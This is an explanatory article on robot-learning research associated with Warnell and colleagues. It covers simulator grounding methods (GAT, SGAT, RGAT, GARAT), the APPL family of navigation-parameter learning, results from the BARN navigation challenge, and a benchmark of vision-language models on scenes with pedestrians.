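Video PreTraining and the Virtual Try-On system keep BCO's labelling and cloning but replace its random exploration. Their inverse dynamics models learn from recorded play or from robots that people control remotely, which presumably covers skilled behaviour much better than random movement does. The labels still contain errors, and *Agentic World Modeling* reports that these accumulate at the edges of the training data, where reliable labels matter most. The Virtual Try-On system's model places the wrist less accurately than a separate reconstruction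 of the human hand does, so its developers use that reconstruction to correct the wrist positions.

### Grounding a simulator

An inverse dynamics model can also help a robot learn in simulation. Simulated practice is cheap and cannot damage the robot, but every simulator's physics is partly wrong, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on the real robot. *Grounding* a simulator means using data from the real robot to make the simulator behave more like the robot.

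Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, introduced the method, known as GAT, on which Warnell later worked. GAT leaves the simulator's physics alone and changes the actions that go into it, so it also works with a simulator whose inner workings the user cannot edit. It needs two learned models. The first, f, predicts the next state of the real robot after action a in state s. The second, f_sim⁻¹, is an inverse dynamics model of the simulator. Together they give the replacement action:

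g(s,a) = f_sim⁻¹(s, f(s,a))

Suppose the simulated cart still moves 1 cm per unit of command, but the real cart drags on a carpet and moves only 0.8 cm. At 10 cm the policy issues a command of 5. The first model predicts that the real cart would end up at 14 cm. The second calculates that the simulated cart needs a command of 4 to get there, so GAT sends 4 to the simulator instead of 5. The policy's command of 5 now moves the simulated cart 4 cm, as it would the real cart.

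A policy that has to reach 14 cm therefore learns to command 5. GAT does not replace commands on the real cart, so the cart receives the 5 and stops at 14 cm. Without grounding, the policy would have learned to command 4, and the real cart would have stopped at 13.2 cm.

Hanna and Stone used GAT to speed up the walk of a NAO, a small humanoid robot that plays in the RoboCup football competitions. They started from a hand-coded walk that leading teams had used, which moved the physical robot at 19.52 cm/s. Two rounds of grounding and learning made it 43% faster. The first round took 30,000 simulated walks but only 65 real ones.

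*Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning* (Hanna, Desai and colleagues, 2021), a journal article that Warnell co-wrote, added more controlled tests. In one, a second, more accurate simulator stood in for the real robot. Learning without grounding failed to produce a stable improvement in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 5 when random noise was added to the actions and 1 with GAT.

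### When the ground is uneven

GAT's first model predicts a single next state, so when an action can have several results, the grounded simulator reproduces only one of them. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (Desai, Karnan and colleagues, including Warnell, 2020) changes the model to predict a probability distribution over next states. This version, SGAT, draws a next state from the distribution and then finds the simulator action that leads to it.

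The first test of SGAT used a grid where an agent walks past a cliff to reach a goal. In the version that stood in for the real world, the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. The GAT agent, trained without those random moves, always took the shortest path along the edge. SGAT scored higher than GAT at every noise level between no random moves and completely random movement.

The main experiment used a physical NAO. Desai and colleagues put foam packing material under the turf of a robot football field to vary the forces on the robot's feet from step to step. They started from a standard walk with 16 adjustable settings, which averaged 14.66 cm/s on this surface and always ended in a fall. For each method, they grounded a simulator with data from the robot and then searched for better settings in simulation, testing 150 candidates at a time. Each candidate's score was its forward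 speed in cm/s, minus 15 if it fell. After each of two rounds of grounding, the robot tried the best walk ten times over a 3-metre course.

| Method | Speed after round 1 (cm/s) | Falls in 10 walks | Speed after round 2 (cm/s) | Falls in 10 walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 15.7 | 6 | 18.5 | 10 |
| SGAT | 16.9 | 0 | 18.0 | 1 |

The robot leaned forward to gain speed when trained with GAT, but took shorter steps and stayed upright when trained with SGAT. On flat ground the two methods produced very similar walks. The difference in falls is too large to attribute to chance variation between walks, but each set of ten walks tested a single learned policy, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the results would vary if Desai and colleagues retrained the robot with both methods.

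### Correcting a simulator as a form of imitation

GAT also feeds the output of one learned model into another, which compounds their errors. Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, again with Warnell, replaced the inverse dynamics model with a network that learns by reinforcement learning. In this version, RGAT, the network's reward is

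−‖f(s,a) − s′‖²

where s′ is the state that the simulator actually reaches. The reward is highest, at 0, when the simulator lands exactly where f predicts the robot would. The network outputs a change to the action, so for the cart it would learn to output −1 in place of GAT's 4.

The improvement mattered for larger policies. In a pendulum-balancing task, both GAT and RGAT worked when the policy network had one layer of four units, but only RGAT worked with two layers of 64. In a hopping task, GAT barely helped, while RGAT soon matched a policy trained directly in the target environment. The "real" system in these experiments was a modified copy of the simulator, not a physical robot. In the hopping task, the modified copy had a torso 27% heavier.

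RGAT's correcting network is itself an agent that observes a state and a proposed action and chooses a replacement. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, showed that this agent's problem is imitation from observation, with the recordings from the real system as demonstrations. For the cart, a recording shows that a command of 5 at 10 cm led to 14 cm, but it lacks the action the agent must learn, which is the command that would have had the same effect in the simulator.

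GAT finds the corrected action with an inverse dynamics model, much as BCO does. Desai, Karnan, Warnell and their colleagues instead based their method, GARAT, on GAIfO. GARAT trains a discriminator to distinguish the target system from the grounded simulator, given a state, the policy's action and the next state. The correcting network receives a reward of −log D(s,a,s′), which is highest when the two are hard to tell apart.

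All the tests of GARAT involved transfer from one simulator to another. The most realistic test used two simulators of the four-legged robot Minitaur, one of which engineers had carefully matched to the real machine. Using 1,000 transitions from the more accurate simulator, GARAT reached more than 80% of the best achievable performance in that simulator. GAT, the next best method, reached at most 50% with ten times as much data.

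### Limits and current use

These methods can work only if some action in the simulator reproduces the real effect. If the simulated cart can move at most 10 cm in a step and the real one slides 12 cm on a wet floor, no replacement command can reproduce the slide. The corrections are also local. As the policy changes, it reaches states that the robot's data did not cover, and Desai and colleagues warn that a grounded simulator can then give false confidence. Hanna and colleagues expected GAT to suit physical systems better than systems that depend on human behaviour, though *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (2025) has since extended it to traffic control.

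Corrections much like RGAT's now help train humanoid robots. *ASAP* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find a "delta action" Δa, which it adds to the action before the simulator computes the next state:

s′ = f_sim(s, a + Δa)

*From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) trains a separate correction for each group of similar motions. These were more accurate than one general correction, as expected if corrections are local.

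*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes another option for developers who can edit the simulator, which is to correct the simulated motors. The correction applies at every simulation step instead of once per decision, so it can represent errors that a change of action cannot.

*TAM* (2026) argues that GAT and ASAP usually tie the correction to a particular policy, task or round of data collection, so a new policy may require new recordings from the robot. TAM instead trains its correction on simulated disturbances, and changing the task requires no further real-world data.

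## APPL and BARN: tuning and testing robot navigation

Like GAT, *adaptive planner parameter learning* (APPL) improves an existing system without replacing it. Warnell and his colleagues introduced APPL in 2020 for robot navigation. A conventional navigation system still drives the robot, and APPL only learns to adjust that system's *planner parameters*, the settings an engineer would otherwise tune by hand.

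Such a system usually has two layers. A global planner finds a rough route, and a local planner decides from moment to moment how fast to drive and turn. Most APPL experiments use the Dynamic Window Approach (DWA) as the local planner. It predicts where many combinations of forward and turning speed would take the robot, then picks the one that best balances clearance from obstacles, closeness to the route and progress towards the goal. Its parameters include the top speed, the number of combinations to try, the weights on the three criteria and the safety margin around obstacles.

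The planner's best settings vary from place to place. Few movements fit through a narrow gap, so the planner has to try many to find one that works, and the robot has to slow down while the planner computes. In an open space, the same settings waste time.

In the Army Research Laboratory's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020), Warnell gave the example of a human driver slowing down in a tight corridor. After learning from that drive, the vehicle reduced its top speed and spent more computation on each decision in similar places, and it got through other tight corridors where it had failed before. Warnell said that soldiers could improve autonomous systems "simply by operating their vehicles as normal", and expected such techniques to contribute to the Army's next generation of combat vehicles.

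### APPLD: learning from one drive

The method in Warnell's example is APPLD, in which the D stands for demonstration. A person drives the robot through the course once with a game controller while the robot records its sensor readings x and the person's commands a. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *APPLD*, then process the recording in three steps:

1. An algorithm looks for moments when the readings or commands change character, for instance when the walls close in and the driver slows down. Each stretch between two such moments is a *context*. The algorithm also works out how many contexts there are.
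2. For each context, a search finds the parameters θ that bring the planner's commands G(x; θ) closest to the person's, by minimising the sum of ‖a − G(x; θ)‖² over the stretch.
3. A small neural network learns to tell from the sensor readings which context the robot is in. While driving, the robot takes the most common answer over its last few readings, so that one odd reading does not change the settings.

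To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose the person drove through a gap at 0.2 m/s. The planner would have commanded 0.5 m/s with one set of parameters, a squared error of 0.09, and 0.3 m/s with another, a squared error of 0.01. The search would choose the second set. Because the search uses only the planner's outputs, it works with planners whose inner workings are unknown.

Xiao and colleagues tested APPLD on a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot with a top speed of 2 m/s, in a maze with four kinds of terrain. The driver was a co-author who had played video games but did not know how the planner worked. Fitting the parameters took about eight hours on a laptop. The robot then drove the maze ten times with each method, and a failed run counted as 60 seconds.

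| Part of the maze | Human driver (s) | Default settings (s) | APPLD (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved walls | 12.1 | 30.2 | 9.4 |
| Obstacle field | 9.0 | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| Narrow corridor | 24.1 | 49.5 (8 of 10 runs failed) | 19.1 |
| Open space | 7.3 | 15.1 | 7.2 |

APPLD never failed, and its average total time of 43 seconds was faster than the driver's 52. Using separate parameters for each context was essential. When Xiao and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to the whole drive, the robot failed 9 of 10 runs along the curved walls and every run in the obstacle field and the corridor.

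The learned corridor settings match Warnell's description. The top speed fell from the default 0.5 m/s to 0.25 m/s, and the number of speed combinations rose from 120 (6 forward speeds times 20 turning speeds) to 472 (8 times 59).

The comparison with the driver uses only one human run. Some of the gain over the default comes from raising a low speed limit, since the default settings limited a robot capable of 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s, even in open space. The robot was tested on the course where it had been taught, so Warnell's remark about other corridors goes beyond what this experiment tested. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *APPLI*, did not expect APPLD to work well in places the demonstration had not covered.

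A second test used another robot and another planner in an office hallway. Roboticists had spent several days tuning that robot to drive in straight lines. APPLD's settings, learned from a 17-second drive, reproduced the driver's commands more closely than the roboticists' settings did. APPLD is designed to match those commands, but Xiao and colleagues also judged the robot's driving to be better.

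### APPLI: stepping in when something goes wrong

In APPLI, the person watches the robot and takes over only when it fails or drives badly. They return it to where the problem began and drive the difficult stretch. Each intervention becomes a context with its own parameters, fitted as in APPLD. The network that recognises contexts also estimates its confidence, and the robot goes back to its default settings when confidence is low.

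Wang and colleagues trained a Jackal robot with four interventions, two after it failed and two where it drove slowly or jerkily. Over five runs on the training course, it averaged 70.6 seconds, compared with 134.0 with default settings. On a new course, it took 59.0 seconds, compared with 109.2.

Adding demonstrations of the parts the robot already handled well made it slower on both courses, apparently because the human drove some of them more cautiously than the planner did. Returning to the default settings mattered most when the robot had little to learn from. When it learned only from the two interventions that followed failures, the robot was 31% slower in simulation than the default planner if it could not return to them, and 1% faster if it could.

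### APPLE: scoring the driving

APPLI still needs someone who can drive the robot, but with *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) the person only has to judge how well it is driving, as Deep TAMER's trainers judged play in a video game. *APPLE* starts with a library of parameter sets for the planner. A feedback model F(x, θ) learns to predict the score the person would give if the planner used set θ in situation x, and the robot switches to the set with the highest predicted score.

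Suppose the library has a fast parameter set and a careful one. The robot enters a narrow gap with the fast set and gets stuck. The person presses the button for bad driving, without needing to know which set is active. The fast set's predicted score in narrow gaps falls to 0.3, while the careful set's is 0.8, so the robot uses the careful set at the next gap.

Deep TAMER's feedback model rates individual movements, such as moving the player up, while APPLE's rates parameter sets for the planner, which still works out the movements. The robot therefore has only a few parameter sets to compare, and even with a poor one, the planner still looks for a path around obstacles. This makes experimenting safer than trying random motor commands, though the robot can still crash. In the APPLD maze, the default settings caused collisions when the robot got stuck and tried to free itself. However, feedback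 cannot teach the robot a movement that the planner would not produce under any available setting.

APPLE is myopic for the same reason as TAMER, but it treats a lack of feedback differently. In the physical test, the trainer pressed a button only when the robot drove badly, and all other driving counted as good. This saves the trainer effort, but bad driving also counts as good whenever the trainer looks away.

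In that test, a co-author acted as the trainer and followed a Jackal through ten runs in about 30 minutes. The robot recorded feedback twice a second and tried a random parameter set 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues then ran each method five times on the training course and on a new one. They report average times but not the number of failures.

| Course | Default settings (s) | APPLI (s) | APPLE (s) |
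|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 143.1 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| New | 150.5 | 86.4 | 83.9 |

In *APPL*, an overview of the whole family, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that APPLE's lead over APPLI is not statistically significant. But APPLE did about as well with a simpler kind of input. In a later test on a harder course, a trainer's feedback on that course cut the average time from 88.8 seconds with APPLI to 76.4, a significant difference.

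Someone with more skill still has to prepare the library. Four of the five sets in the physical test came from earlier interventions, and Wang and colleagues found that APPLE usually fails to learn without reasonably good starting sets. They suggest rough manual tuning as an alternative, but that also takes some knowledge of the planner.

They also built a version that can choose any values within set ranges. They tested both versions in simulation, replacing the trainer with a formula that scored the robot's speed towards the next point on its route. Three levels of feedback worked clearly better than two. Finer scales helped little, except that continuous scores further improved the second version. This training used 2.5 million scores, which would take a person 29 days to give at one per second, so the half-hour physical test is a better guide to what human trainers can achieve.

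### APPLR: trial and error

*APPLR* (Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) needs no human input. It uses reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward for progress and penalties for elapsed time and closeness to obstacles. Because the agent adds up future rewards, it can learn to slow down before a turn to leave it faster. Training took about six hours on 500 processors.

On a physical course it had not seen before, APPLR averaged 34.4 seconds over five runs. APPLD took 43.2 seconds, even though it had learned from a demonstration on that course, and the default settings took 72.8. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator's caution limited APPLD.

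According to UT Austin's *UT Leads Defense Research in Robotics*, research groups at the university later moved APPL onto Army research vehicles. *APPLV* (2026) extends the APPL family to vision-language-action models, which connect images and text to a robot's actions.

### Should learning replace the planner?

*Motion Planning and Control for Mobile Robot Navigation Using Machine Learning* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Warnell co-wrote, supports keeping the conventional planner. It covers 74 papers, 43 of them on *end-to-end* systems, which turn sensor readings directly into motion commands. No end-to-end system demonstrated an improvement over conventional navigation on the standard task of reaching a goal without a collision, and fifteen could not accept a destination from the user. Eight papers did report an improvement, and all eight had applied learning to one part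 of a conventional system.

Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that learning one part is a smaller problem, and the rest of the system already works. Conventional parts can also enforce safety limits and let engineers trace a mistake to its cause. Only 12 of the 74 papers described any safety assurance, and in each case it came from a conventional part.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the end-to-end papers did not compare their systems with a conventional planner, so it is unknown which would have performed better. Three of the eight successful papers shared authors with the survey, and two others did not test on a physical robot.

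End-to-end learning also has advantages. Designers don't have to divide the problem into parts in advance. The system can work directly from camera images, whereas conventional methods depend on elaborate and often fragile image processing, and it can use cheaper sensors. It can also learn behaviour that is hard to write down as a rule, such as how to pass people politely. In the Army's 2020 release, Stone objected that such systems need a lot of data and may behave unsafely. An open competition has since tested both approaches on the same courses.

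### The BARN courses

BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) is a set of 300 simulated obstacle courses, each 5 metres square. A cellular automaton generates each course by starting with a grid of randomly filled and empty cells and repeatedly updating each cell according to its neighbours, so that scattered obstacles merge into irregular clumps. Some courses are almost open, while others leave barely enough room for the robot.

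The annual BARN Challenge began in 2022 at a major robotics conference. Teams write the navigation software for a standard Jackal with a laser scanner. For the 2024 edition, which Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, describe, the organisers ran each entry ten times on 50 unpublished courses. A run with a collision scored 0. Otherwise the score was

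s = OT / clip(AT, 2·OT, 8·OT)

AT is the actual time, and OT is the time the robot would need to drive the shortest path at its full 2 m/s. The clip function raises any AT below 2·OT to 2·OT and lowers any AT above 8·OT to 8·OT. On a 10-metre path, OT is 5 seconds. A robot that finishes in 10 seconds or less scores 0.5, the maximum. One that takes 20 seconds scores 0.25, and one that takes 40 seconds or more scores 0.125.

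The best four teams went on to the finals in Yokohama. The organisers built three courses there from 120 cardboard boxes, leaving the robots only a few centimetres of clearance. Each team had five timed attempts per course, and its best three counted.

| Team | Simulation score | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Counted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiCS-KI | 0.476 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
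| AIMS | 0.472 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| EIT-NUS | 0.380 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| MLDA_EEE | 0.248 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 9 |

Simulation scores did not predict the results of the finals well. MLDA_EEE had the lowest simulation score of the four teams but took second place by driving faster than AIMS, while EIT-NUS did not complete any runs. AIMS and LiCS-KI had nearly equal simulation scores, but AIMS failed every attempt on the second course, possibly because of a software bug, and was the only team to finish the third course.

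The winner is evidence against the survey's advice. LiCS-KI's neural network turned laser readings and the next point on the route directly into speed commands. It had learned by behavioural cloning from the previous year's winning system, with random noise added to the commands so that the recordings included recoveries from small errors. But LiCS-KI also used some conventional parts. A standard algorithm planned the route, and for the physical runs the team added a geometric check that intervened before a collision.

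The organisers' reference systems show the same pattern. The simulation ranking lists two end-to-end systems alongside second-placed AIMS, APPLR alongside third-placed EIT-NUS, and ordinary DWA alongside MLDA_EEE. APPLR evidently improved on DWA, the planner it adjusts, but end-to-end learning did better still.

Tuning still mattered, though. According to Clearpath Robotics' *Jackal UGV shines in ICRA 2022 autonomous navigation challenge* (2022), the first winners used a conventional planner and worked hard on its parameters. In 2024, MLDA_EEE used hand-written rules to switch between sets of parameters when an obstacle came within 1 metre or half a metre, whereas APPL learns this kind of switching.

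Five teams entered the first competition, described in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022). The report of the same title from 2023 lists ten teams, one of which finished all three physical courses. The organisers responded by making the 2024 courses harder, and entries fell to six. The challenge moved to Atlanta in 2025 and Vienna in 2026, and the organisers still consider the problem far from solved. Warnell is not an author of the 2025 report, which *Peter Stone's Selected Publications* lists under March 2026.

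### Understanding scenes with people

The obstacles in the BARN Challenge stand still. Among pedestrians, a robot also has to judge where people are going and whether they are making way for it. In *SocialNav-SUB* (2025), Munje, Tang, Warnell and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, understand such scenes well enough to help.

They took 60 short scenes, averaging 6.65 people each, from recordings of robots that people had steered through crowds on a university campus. The models received the camera images and a view from above, with a numbered circle marking each person. The models then answered 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they moved, and whether and how they were interacting with the robot.

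At least five people answered the questions for each scene. A model's score on a question is the share of those people who gave the same answer as the model, so if three of five say a pedestrian is in the robot's way, a model that agrees with them scores 0.6. Since people often disagree, even someone who always gave the most common answer would average only 0.74.

| Source of answers | Average agreement |
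|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.62 |
| Average person | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 (Google) | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.50 |
| LLaVa-Next-Video (open model) | 0.46 |

The best model did slightly better than the average person but worse than a set of simple rules that used the pedestrians' positions. The rules had an advantage because they received those positions as numbers, while the models had to work them out from images. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

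o4-mini came closest to the human consensus on questions about interactions, with 0.66 against 0.76, and was further behind on where people were, with 0.54 against 0.71. Better scene understanding also seems to help with navigation itself. When Munje and colleagues gave the models additional information about a scene, the models' choices of where to drive next came closer to those of the human operators. They propose testing hybrid systems in which a vision-language model handles the social reasoning and dedicated modules make up for its weaknesses.
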